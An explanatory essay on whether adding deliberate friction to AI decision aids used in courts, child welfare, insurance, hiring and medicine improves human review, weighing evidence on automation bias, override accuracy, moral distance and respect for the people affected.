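# Deliberate friction in AI tools for decisions about people

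## What AI decision tools take out of decisions about people

A decision aid is software that gives a score, flag or recommendation about a person to someone who then makes a decision about them. Courts, child welfare offices, insurers, employers and hospitals all use decision aids. Some use machine learning, and others use a points table that a clerk could add up by hand. The reviewer (the judge, caseworker, doctor or recruiter who sees the output) keeps the formal power to decide otherwise.

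Agreeing with the software takes little effort, in some offices only seconds per case, because it has already done the searching and weighing. With deliberate friction, a designer or manager restores some of that effort by adding a step that requires time or thought from the reviewer before the decision takes effect. Whether this is a good idea depends partly on what the tool removed, and partly on whether the extra effort helps reviewers catch its mistakes or just leads them to overrule its correct answers.

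### From data to signature

A decision aid usually collects data about a person and converts it into a score or category. A reviewer then sees the result on a screen and signs off on it or overrides it.

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used an AI tool to help screen reports of suspected child abuse and neglect since August 2016. When someone calls the county's hotline, the tool pulls records on the children and adults involved, including earlier child welfare contact and criminal history. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), these records contain hundreds of data elements, which the tool combines into one number. That number estimates how likely the child is to come to harm within two years, according to the county's public description of the system, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. A call screener and a supervisor then decide whether to open an investigation. Investigation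 is the default for the cases that the tool marks as most serious, but staff can depart from it and often do. They followed the default 61 percent of the time between December 2016 and November 2018, according to the county's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

Bail decisions can rely on far less data. The Public Safety Assessment, which Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted statewide, uses nine facts about a defendant, such as age at arrest, pending charges, earlier convictions and missed court dates. Each fact earns points, according to *How the PSA Works*, a guide from APPR, the organisation that helps courts use the tool. The points convert into two scores from 1 to 6, for the likelihood of missing court and of a new arrest, plus a yes-or-no flag for violence. A locally written table matches the scores to conditions of release. The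 judge sees all this and decides. The assessment does not recommend detention or release, according to APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, and judges typically also have the facts of the case and may hear from both sides.

In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) considers a company that wants software to sort job applications. Before anyone applies, someone has to define a good employee for the system, and "sells the most" would sort applicants differently from "is never late". If poorer people live further from work and so arrive late more often, the second definition counts against them however well they do the job. The recruiter receives the applications already sorted by the chosen definition, and may never open those at the bottom if they read from the top.

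Health insurers use predictions to decide how much care to pay for. Ross and Herman, reporters for the health news outlet STAT, followed the case of a nursing home patient named Walter, whose insurer had hired NaviHealth to manage such care. NaviHealth's algorithm estimated that Walter would need a stay of 16.6 days. Two days before the payment denial, one of the company's medical directors cited that estimate when asserting that Walter had recovered enough for his coverage to end. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) cites a survey of 93 insurance companies in 16 states, which found that 84 percent of the companies used AI or machine learning for tasks that include deciding in advance whether to cover a treatment.

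### What the older process contained

The most obvious loss is time spent on the file. Before Allegheny County had its tool, call workers had information from the call and direct access to the same administrative records the tool uses, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). They had to read the records to learn anything from them. The county presents the time saved as a benefit, and it has a point, since nobody can systematically weigh hundreds of data elements in the time available to respond to a report.

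The insurer UnitedHealthcare provides a rare measurement of how much time automation can take out of a review. An October 2024 staff report by the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations describes how an internal company committee approved "Machine Assisted Prior Authorization" in April 2021. The committee heard that a doctor or nurse would still have to verify the primary evidence, but that in tests, the tool had cut the average review by six to ten minutes. Clinicians therefore still had to sign off, but spent less time reading. The company's denial rate for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) rose from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022, while it was automating the process in several ways. That timing does not establish that faster reviews caused the denials. The pattern of denials has continued. In a July letter to the company, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee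 on Investigations (2026) wrote that two new inspector general reports closely tracked its earlier findings.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes how another American county handles reports of child maltreatment through a process that still includes written reasoning and colleagues' opinions. Teams of about five workers meet each weekday morning. One member looks up records while another types the main points into a shared document, and the team discusses what to do and writes down the next steps. This leaves a record of what the team noticed and gives several people the chance to object. A lone reviewer with a score can reach the same decision without leaving that record or hearing from colleagues. In Walter's case, NaviHealth's assessments repeatedly cited the algorithm's estimate of how long she would need care, so the estimate became part of the stated reasons for ending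 that care.

Tools that run on records can also reduce contact with the person affected, because they don't require it. A court could look up all nine facts used in the Public Safety Assessment without anyone speaking to the defendant. In *The Pretrial Interview*, a set of slides for agencies that prepare bail cases, Kennedy, Hankey and colleagues argue for talking to defendants anyway. An interview can bring out mitigating circumstances, or a job that the defendant would lose under badly chosen release conditions. The first excuse they list for agencies skipping the interview is "My outcome assessment doesn't require one".

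Decision tools do not always cause these losses. The county that Grimon and Mills studied kept its morning meetings and added a risk score from 1 to 20, which teams could consult for a randomly chosen set of families. Children's hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21 percent relative to the control group, while the overall rate of investigation stayed the same. The teams did not follow the score mechanically, and their notes suggest that it shifted their attention to information the tool could not take into account, such as recent changes in the family. This seems to me the most useful single case for distinguishing having a tool from deliberating less, which people tend to confuse.

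The older process also had parts that were not worth keeping. Grimon and Mills calculate that in California most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school whose admissions program, in the 1980s, discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background because it had learned from earlier human selectors' choices. AI can even replace a colleague's opinion in some cases. A Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with standard double reading, in which two people examine each image. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, that the AI-supported arm found more cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0) with 44 percent less reading work.

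### Overreliance

The danger of signing off quickly is overreliance, or accepting the tool's advice when it is wrong. Psychologists also call this automation bias. A reviewer who does this adds nothing in the cases where a human check was supposed to help.

In the 2023 study *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale that helps doctors choose the next step in care. The radiologists saw a suggested category beside each image, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but the researchers had planted 12 wrong ones among the other 40.

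| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced readers still misread more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. They averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiologists' society that publishes the journal.

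The table compares readings under right advice with readings under wrong advice and doesn't show how the radiologists would have done alone, so some of the drop may come from right advice improving their readings. Sánchez adds that the AI was simulated, that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment is good evidence that specialists can be swayed, but it doesn't reliably show how often this happens in a clinic.

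The problem persists with more recent systems. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in AI literacy, worked through six cases with suggestions from a language model. Physicians whose suggestions contained serious errors, planted in three of the cases, reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. Because everyone had taken the training, the trial doesn't show whether it helped. In another experiment in the same review, the same wrong advice did about as much damage whether physicians believed it came from an AI or a human expert. Overreliance may therefore have more to do with how people take advice when they are unsure than with machines.

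### Four kinds of friction

Each of the main proposals for friction tries to restore something that a fast tool can remove.

Pauses and waits put time back into a decision. Some are cognitive forcing, an interface step meant to make people think before they accept advice. The screen may hold back the recommendation for half a minute, or it may use a decide-first design, which requires the reviewer to record a judgment before seeing the recommendation. A cooling-off period is a fixed wait between the decision and its taking effect.

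Requiring reviewers to give reasons restores the written record. This is usually done with a justification prompt, a field that the reviewer must fill in before the system accepts the decision. An office can require reasons for every decision or only for some, but requiring them only when the reviewer disagrees with the tool makes it easier to agree than to disagree.

Adding a second reviewer brings a colleague back into the decision. Under the two-person rule, the strict form of this, a decision takes effect only after two people have separately confirmed it. The confirmations must be separate because a reviewer who sees a colleague's signature beside the tool's flag can rely on both instead of making their own judgment.

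A photograph, a personal statement or a conversation restores some of the contact with the individual. People hope this will help partly because of the identifiable-victim effect, the tendency to respond more strongly to one known individual than to statistics about many. Such information might reveal a fact that the tool lacked, or it might only make the reviewer more sympathetic, which is a different kind of improvement.

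### Measuring whether a reviewer helps

An office might review 1,000 benefit claims a month that a tool has flagged as fraudulent. If 900 of the flags are correct, the other 100 are on claims from people who have committed no fraud. A caseworker sees the same flag on all 1,000 claims and must uphold or override each one.

Two rates describe how well the caseworker does. The catch rate is the share of the tool's 100 wrong recommendations that the caseworker overrides, and the false override rate is the share of its 900 right recommendations that the caseworker overrides. A caseworker who approves everything scores zero on both, and one who overrides everything scores 100 percent on both, though neither has told right recommendations from wrong ones. Friction that only makes caseworkers suspicious will raise both rates, while friction that helps them tell the difference will raise the catch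 rate and leave the false override rate about the same.

In the mammography results, radiologists rejected between 18 and 20 percent of the right suggestions, which is their false override rate. Their catch rate was at least the share in the table's last column. It may have been higher, because a radiologist could reject a wrong category and then pick another wrong one. A fraud flag allows only two answers, so overriding a wrong flag always gives the right answer.

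Researchers do not always report both rates. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. Thirteen measured over-reliance, but only eight measured under-reliance, the rejection of correct advice. Definitions also differ. One formula in the review divides the number of cases where a person switched from a correct answer to the tool's wrong one by the number of cases where person and tool initially disagreed. By that formula, a caseworker who would have suspected an innocent claimant without the flag has not over-relied on it, although the claimant still counts as missed in the catch rate.

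The formula also requires a first answer for comparison, and 20 of the 22 studies collected one before showing the advice. Because this is itself a decide-first design, laboratory figures for overreliance may be lower than they would be in an office where the flag is the first thing a caseworker sees.

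## The case for putting friction back

Some people who want slower tools expect them to catch more errors. Others would want them even if the number of errors stayed the same, because they think quickly agreeing with a tool makes officials callous, or because they think the person affected is owed more consideration than a single click. These arguments need different evidence, and a pause that achieves one of these aims may not achieve the others.

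### Interfaces that discourage thinking

Interface designers usually try to spare people effort, as in the well-known maxim "Don't Make Me Think". Natali (2023), in *Per Aspera ad Astra, or Flourishing via Friction*, argues that this is the wrong aim for a decision aid. Natali was then a doctoral student of Federico Cabitza at the University of Milano-Bicocca. In 2019, Cabitza's group had used the term "programmed inefficiencies" for features that deliberately make a tool's output slower to interpret. Its members now call the broader approach frictional AI.

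Natali and colleagues argue that people rely too much on AI tools because a finished answer shapes the work that follows. A doctor who opens an X-ray and sees "no fracture" beside it starts from a conclusion, and may then look mainly for signs that confirm it, consider fewer alternatives and stop sooner. This can happen to diligent, well-trained doctors, so the group holds designers responsible instead of blaming users' biases. They also worry that doctors who seldom form their own opinion may eventually lose the ability to, and that their power to override the tool would then be of little use even when they took their time.

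Natali proposes four designs. A cautious tool gives several possible answers with the probability that the right one is among them, and may decline to answer. A comparative tool retrieves similar past cases with known outcomes, which can replace advice. A judicial tool presents arguments for conflicting decisions, as opposing lawyers would. In an adjunct design, the reviewer first answers, fills in a checklist or waits, and the tool then gives a second opinion.

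Only the adjunct design requires an extra step. The other three remove the single answer that a hurried reviewer could accept. This may be the more promising idea, because a reviewer shown two opposing arguments can't simply approve both. The reviewer could still side with whichever argument is better written, and Natali concedes that the judicial design does not remove this risk.

The early evidence was modest. In a radiology study at the Milan laboratory, doctors gave their own reading before seeing the three most similar cases from a database. Accuracy improved by about 2 percent, which was not statistically significant, but the doctors found the help useful, especially the less experienced ones.

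After later studies with radiologists, the group concluded more confidently that structured friction can reduce inappropriate reliance without an unacceptable loss of performance, and that radiologists feel it suits the way they already interpret images. In one design, the radiologist sees the tool's verdict on an X-ray beside two similar past X-rays, one the tool classified correctly and one it got wrong, and has to judge which of the two the new image resembles more. Explanations are the more common remedy, but a persuasive explanation can make wrong advice more convincing. The group turned to designs like this one partly because explanations often failed to correct reliance.

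How much lost performance is acceptable depends on how much the errors harm patients. Radiologists' approval is not enough to decide this, because doctors in the first study also liked a tool that had barely helped them. A caseworker who sees only a risk score also has much less to think about during a pause than a radiologist, who has the image itself.

### Moral distance

An alert reviewer can still treat someone carelessly. Writers on business ethics explain this partly by moral distance, the idea that people feel less responsible for harm they cause when they are far from the people they harm. The sociologist Zygmunt Bauman used the idea to explain how ordinary officials could take part in the Holocaust, and philosophers have since applied it to drone pilots.

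Some of this distance is physical, temporal or cultural. Amazon has used software to rate its delivery drivers and automated emails to dismiss some of them. A manager who had to dismiss a driver in person might first hear why the parcels were late. An admissions program can create cultural distance when it converts foreign grades by formula. In Spain only about one student in twenty receives the top grade, so a conversion to a more generous system will underrate Spanish applicants unless someone knows to adjust for this.

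Bureaucratic distance comes from how an organisation divides up a decision. In a benefits office, analysts may build the model, a manager may choose the score that triggers an investigation, and a caseworker may click to open it. Each can regard the outcome as someone else's doing. Following rules strictly can have a similar effect, since an official who has applied a rule correctly may feel no need to ask how the decision affected the person.

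As a remedy, these writers turn to the ethics of care, a school of moral philosophy that grew out of the psychologist Carol Gilligan's work. It starts from the needs and circumstances of particular people and gives less weight to general principles. In a decision aid, this would mean learning about a person's situation and letting that person speak before the decision takes effect. Locking the screen for half a minute would not be enough. The same writers accept that distance has advantages, because an official who never meets the applicants finds it harder to favour friends.

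Experiments on discrimination give this argument some indirect support. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues report eight studies. In one, 770 Americans read about a technology company that hired almost no women because the first stage of its screening systematically gave them lower ratings. Some were told that a human resources specialist had rated the applications, and the rest that an algorithm had. On a scale from 0 to 100, outrage at the discrimination averaged 73 when the rater was human and 61 when it was an algorithm.

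The difference had not been statistically significant in the first 240 people, so the researchers registered a plan for a larger sample and added participants. Five further experiments on race, age and sex discrimination found a difference in the same direction. The effect was smallest in the largest sample, 1,503 people in the UK. In another of the eight studies, people were less likely to hold a company legally liable when its algorithm had discriminated. If public anger and lawsuits are what force organisations to fix discriminatory systems, these systems could last longer than a prejudiced employee would.

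But the participants were onlookers who did not use a tool to rate applicants, so the experiments cannot show that recruiters become harsher or more careless when they use one. People were also less outraged because they attributed less prejudice to the algorithm, not because of distance. After the researchers accounted for this, outrage did not differ significantly between discrimination by a human and by an algorithm. Slowing down the reviewer would not obviously change how prejudiced people believe an algorithm to be.

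The experiments also don't consistently show that using an algorithm protects an organisation from blame. Bigman and colleagues found that before people learned of the discrimination, they were angrier at a company that screened with an algorithm than at one that used a human (24 against 11 out of 100). Afterwards, the scores were 65 for the company with the algorithm and 60 for the one with the human, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a different study, people compared two discriminating companies side by side and judged the one with the algorithm slightly less harshly, at 54 against 60.

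### What the person affected is owed

Suppose two benefits offices use the same tool and reach the same decision in every case. In one office, caseworkers approve the tool's recommendations in batches. In the other, they read each file, decide, and explain the outcome to the claimant. Their catch rates and false override rates are identical, so someone who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer either office. Some philosophers think the first office still wrongs its claimants.

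Susienka's 2026 article *Bearing the Moral Weight* bases this claim on recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect that people are owed because they are human moral agents, whatever their merits. On this view, someone who faces life in prison or the refusal of life-saving treatment deserves a decision-maker who appreciates what the decision means for that person's life and takes responsibility for it. Susienka calls this "bearing the moral weight". A judge who only reports a program's sentence does not bear it, even if every expert would have chosen the same sentence.

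The argument depends on the duties that come with a role, such as a judge's duties to the defendant or a doctor's to the patient. Susienka argues that software cannot take over these duties because it lacks self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability. If the official doesn't take responsibility for the judgment either, nobody does. Officials can also lose the habit of questioning the law. A judge who has to apply a harsh law to the person in front of them keeps having to ask whether the law is just, and may stop asking once software supplies the sentence.

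Susienka concludes that people should have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that public debate should settle which ones. She doubts that giving an official the power to override the tool is enough, since such officials are under pressure to agree with it and may mainly serve to take the blame when something goes wrong. The same doubt applies to many forms of friction, because an official can sit through a delay or fill in a text box and still only pass on the tool's answer.

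One of Susienka's supporting claims, that probability gives no information about an individual case, seems too strong. Doctors choose treatments by how earlier patients fared, and a patient could fairly complain if they ignored those results. It is more defensible to say that someone should also consider what the statistics leave out. Susienka also allows exceptions, such as when people who have suffered biased treatment would rather have an AI decide.

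Speed can also matter morally because societies have norms about how fast decisions should come, as Susser (2022) points out in *Decision Time*. The US Constitution promises defendants a speedy trial, while people expect legislatures to be slow. Automation can upset these norms without anyone deciding to change them. Susser distinguishes how long a decision takes, when it comes, how often people are judged and how they experience it. Credit scores, for example, used to change about once a month. Now they change constantly, so borrowers have less time to notice and correct a problem.

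Susser argues that rushed decisions can be less accurate. A program that removes an online post within a second may misread a joke that the next few messages would have explained. He argues separately that speed can be unfair, because an institution shows whose interests it takes seriously by whom it gives time. Facebook gave politicians and celebrities an extra layer of human review before it removed their posts, while ordinary users got a faster process that made many mistakes. Some lenders have installed devices that disable a car as soon as a borrower with poor credit misses a payment, while people with better credit get time to catch up. The fairness argument would not apply to an office that rushed everyone equally, and Susser says that speed is not always bad.

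He also warns that saving an organisation time can create work elsewhere. If quick first decisions are often wrong, someone has to spend time on appeals, and some of that work can fall on the person affected.

### Reviews that lasted seconds

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months. A system called PXDX checked each claim against a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. Former employees said doctors then refused the claims that didn't match in batches, without seeing any patient records.

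One of the refused claims was for a $350 blood test. The test had confirmed that the patient, a physician named Nick van Terheyden, had the vitamin D deficiency his doctor suspected. Cigna rejected his first appeal because he had no previously documented deficiency. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test. Few patients pursue a claim to outside review, and Cigna estimated that only 5 percent would appeal a PXDX refusal.

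Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that PXDX let doctors reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who led the system's development, said no doctor or nurse reviewed the PXDX claims. He defended the practice, arguing that reviewing a small claim by hand could cost more than paying it and that the system identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse.

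Muney's defence complicates the case for friction, because Cigna had often paid for procedures without review before it put them on the list. In 2014 it was paying every claim for one type of nerve test this way, and it estimated that adding the test to PXDX would lead to more than 17,800 refusals a year. In such cases the system replaced quick approvals with quick refusals, and there was no careful human review to restore. A compulsory pause would also have done little for van Terheyden if the doctor who signed had no patient file to read.

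A US House committee asked Cigna for documents in May 2023. Its chair noted that patients in the company's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals of advance approval, and that about 80 percent of the appealed refusals were overturned, ProPublica reported. The 80 percent figure is not an error rate for PXDX, because those refusals came from a different process and patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Two members of Cigna plans also sued in federal court in California, alleging that the company broke a state requirement for a "thorough, fair, and objective" review, according to The Hospitalist.

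In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers, who said the military had used an AI system called Lavender during the war in Gaza to mark tens of thousands of people as targets for assassination. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* summarises the investigation. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male (quoted in Longreads, 2024).

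The officers also said the military knew the system identified militants correctly only 90 percent of the time. At one point its list reportedly held as many as 37,000 people, so a 10 percent error rate would mean about 3,700 were wrongly marked. Fortune (2024) reported both figures but cautioned that it could not verify the accounts of unnamed sources.

The Israeli military denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The denial about AI contradicts the officers' accounts, but the statement about directives does not, because a rule can require independent examinations that in practice last 20 seconds.

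An analyst at RUSI, a British defence think tank, judged in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that the evidence suggested the military had put speed ahead of accuracy, but that nobody could fully check the claims without access to its systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. If so, longer checks would help only as far as analysts had better information to consult. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) describes other critics who object on grounds of human dignity. For them, a 20-second check could wrong the person targeted even if the identification were correct.

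Two other disputes over American health care drew attention in 2026, but neither comes with a comparable measurement of review time. *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) describes a retired carpenter who had chosen the government-run insurance programme to avoid seeking approval in advance, then found that a private AI vendor would screen his spinal injection first. A lawsuit revealed 5,944 denials and an 83-day wait. Those figures do not show that reviews were hasty, and friction that lengthened the wait would make part of the problem worse.

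The other, older dispute is a lawsuit over nH Predict, the NaviHealth algorithm behind estimates like the one in Walter's case. It has been in federal court since November 2023. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) reports that the suit has survived a major challenge and forced UnitedHealth to hand over internal information. Such records could eventually show how much time clinicians spent on each patient.

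### What advocates would have to show

Advocates who say friction restores attention have to show that it raises the catch rate without a harmful rise in false overrides. They should compare reviewers who use it with reviewers who have the same file and advice but no added step, for long enough that the novelty wears off. Natali also asks whether frictional tools might be only as effective as ordinary ones. Frictional tools could still be worth having if they preserved skill, but showing that would require following the same professionals over a long period.

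The argument about moral distance still lacks an experiment with people who make decisions. The experiment would have to show that reviewers who see only a tool's output treat people worse than reviewers who also hear from the person affected. The difference would have to come mainly from relevant facts the second group learns, such as that a parent has moved out of a violent home, rather than from sympathy alone.

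Error counts cannot prove or refute the claim about respect. Its defenders have to show that a particular step makes the reviewer treat the decision as their own, which a countdown on a screen does not guarantee. They also have to say what harm the step may do. If personal consideration led to more wrongful refusals than the tool alone, some people would lose money or treatment so that someone could consider them properly, and many of them might prefer the correct answer. A claimant who needs the money this week also has to wait while the caseworker reflects.

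## The case against: lost accuracy and false assurance

The sceptics' main argument is that a reviewer who slows down may overrule the tool more often, which helps only when the tool is wrong. If the tool is usually right, the reviewer has many more chances to spoil a correct answer than to fix a mistake. Some sceptics also think that compulsory human review protects few people and mostly makes a bad tool easier to defend.

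### How good a reviewer has to be

Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to uphold a fraud flag. Call the tool's error rate e, the reviewer's catch rate c and the false override rate f. An office that always follows the tool decides correctly in a share 1 − e of cases. Once a reviewer can overrule the tool, the correct decisions are the right recommendations that the reviewer leaves alone, (1 − e) × (1 − f), plus the wrong ones that the reviewer overrides, e × c. Subtracting 1 − e from this total gives the effect of the review:

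change in accuracy = e × c − (1 − e) × f

Review therefore raises accuracy only if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × f, which means that more than half of the reviewer's overrides must be correct.

In the benefits office, 100 of the 1,000 flags are wrong, so e is 10 percent and c has to be more than nine times f for overrides to improve accuracy. A caseworker who catches half the wrong flags corrects 50 decisions, but overriding 50 of the 900 correct flags, less than 6 percent of them, would cancel that gain. Even a caseworker who caught every wrong flag would lower the office's accuracy by overriding more than 100 correct ones.

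The requirement gets stricter as tools improve. c must be more than 3 times f at an error rate of 25 percent, 19 times at 5 percent, and 99 times at 1 percent. A software update that lowers the error rate could therefore make a once-helpful review harmful, even if the caseworkers did their job exactly as before.

An office that already has reviewers can judge a new form of friction by applying the same arithmetic to the change in each rate. Suppose a compulsory pause raises the catch rate in the benefits office from 30 to 40 percent, so that caseworkers catch ten more wrong flags. Overriding ten more right flags cancels that gain, and would raise the false override rate by only 1.1 percentage points. An experiment would need thousands of decisions to detect a rise that small.

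The condition assumes that every error is equally harmful and that the reviewer's time is free, and an office may have good reasons to reject both. It also leaves out the claim that people are owed a human decision even when it is no more accurate than the tool's.

### A test with used cars

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) report an experiment that provides all the numbers needed to apply the condition. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. The participants had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, but none was a professional dealer or appraiser. Each judged 16 online listings, shown with photographs, technical details and a verdict from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model. Three car experts had determined the correct answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that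 the AI was right about exactly 75 percent of them.

The AI's advice was right in 75 percent of trials and wrong in 25 percent. Participants overrode right advice in 20.8 percent of all trials, so their false override rate, f, was about 28 percent (20.8 / 75). They overrode wrong advice in 9.7 percent of all trials, so their catch rate, c, was about 39 percent (9.7 / 25). To match the AI's accuracy, they would have needed a catch rate of about 83 percent, three times their false override rate. Their accuracy with the AI's help was about 64 percent (75 − 20.8 + 9.7), 11 points lower than the AI's own.

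The researchers also compared four versions of the screen. The plainest showed only the AI's overall verdict. The fullest added separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, with a written explanation for each. Accuracy was 61.8 percent with the plainest screen and 66.9 percent with the fullest, but this was because people agreed with the AI more often. Their false override rate fell from 32 to 23 percent, and their catch rate fell from 44 to 35 percent, although the drop in catch rate could be chance. Whether the fuller screen made people better reviewers therefore depends on whether they are judged by accuracy or by catch rate.

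Participants had to spend at least 20 seconds on each listing, so they could not click through instantly. Because everyone had the same wait, the study cannot show whether it helped. It also had no group that worked without the AI. Participants earned a fixed fee however well they did, and judging a car's price is different from deciding on a person's benefits.

The most important limitation for decisions about people is that the participants had little information that the AI lacked. They worked from the same kinds of photographs and technical details as the AI, whereas a caseworker may also have spoken to the claimant.

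### Judges and managers who overrule the software

Bail judges have information that risk-scoring tools lack, but most still overrule the tools badly. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city's tool scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention, and judges could overrule it for any reason. They overruled 54 percent of its detention recommendations and 12 percent of its release recommendations.

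Nobody can directly count how many of these overrides were right, because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. The researchers got around this by relying on the largely random assignment of cases to judges. Some judges release almost everyone, so their cases give an idea of how defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved. From this they estimated how much misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) there would have been if the tool had chosen whom to release. They then compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate, so that the comparison reflected whom the judge released rather than how many.

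Overall, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70 percent of them made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10 percent beat the tool.

Defenders of friction could fairly reply that these judges were in a hurry. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. The study therefore measures overrides in a busy court, and judges who took longer might do better. But extra time seems unlikely to fix some of the mistakes, because a judge could spend it thinking about the wrong things. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else whom the police accused of committing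 a serious violent offence while on release.

Public pressure did not help much either, because it made judges agree with the tool more often without making them noticeably better at deciding when to agree. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied judges facing competitive partisan elections. Shortly before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but misconduct rates hardly changed. The judges returned to their old habits soon afterwards.

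Hiring managers have a similar record. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Among managers with similar applicants, those who appeared to hire against the test's recommendations made worse hires on average. *Tests Are Better at Hiring Than You*, an article in the recruitment trade publication ERE, reports that testing lengthened the time people stayed in the job by 15 percent, and that people whom managers hired for other reasons were more likely to quit or lose the job. Length of stay is only one measure of a good hire. Still, managers who overrule a test usually believe they have seen something in the applicant that it missed, and on average these managers were mistaken.

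### What the pooled experiments show

One city's judges and 15 firms' managers could be unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest check, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI performed separately and together. To compare tasks as different as reading scans and spotting fake reviews, the meta-analysis uses Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in average performance as a multiple of the spread between individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

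People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.23. On average, AI advice helps people, but an organisation that cared only about performance on these tasks would do even better by finding out which is stronger and using only that one.

The average combines losses and gains. When the AI was better alone, adding a person made results worse than the AI's by 0.54. When people were better alone, the combination outperformed them by 0.46. One experiment in the meta-analysis showed both effects. The AI was 73 percent accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People alone were only 55 percent accurate on the reviews, and with the AI they reached 69 percent, four points below the AI alone. On the birds, people scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that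 people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI's answer over their own.

The overall loss is less settled than the split. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human supervision of AI, points out that the researchers found no clear effect in either direction when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. That might have meant better tools or better experiments were solving the problem.

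Newer evidence makes this less likely. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may contain errors. But such errors are unlikely to have reproduced the earlier result by chance.

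The best reply to these averages is that most participants never had a chance to learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the 74 papers in the first meta-analysis. The typical study gave people one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and never told them which answers were right. Only ten studies gave such feedback in any condition. With feedback, people using AI did slightly better than whichever of the person or the AI was stronger alone (0.12), and without it they did slightly worse (−0.17), but neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its advice (0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without), although only the second figure is clearly different from zero.

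None of the ten studies assigned feedback at random, so something else about them could explain their better results. Feedback can also be unavailable in practice. A judge never finds out whether a detained defendant would have come to court, and a child welfare worker may hear no more about a family that nobody investigated. The experiments without feedback are probably more realistic for many decisions about people.

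Some of the shortfall may also arise because people can catch few of the AI's errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 420 people with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions ranging from science to detecting deception. The AI was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9 percent of the questions, so knowing whom to believe every time would have added about nine percentage points to the AI's accuracy. Choosing between them based on how confident each was added just 0.4 points, because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

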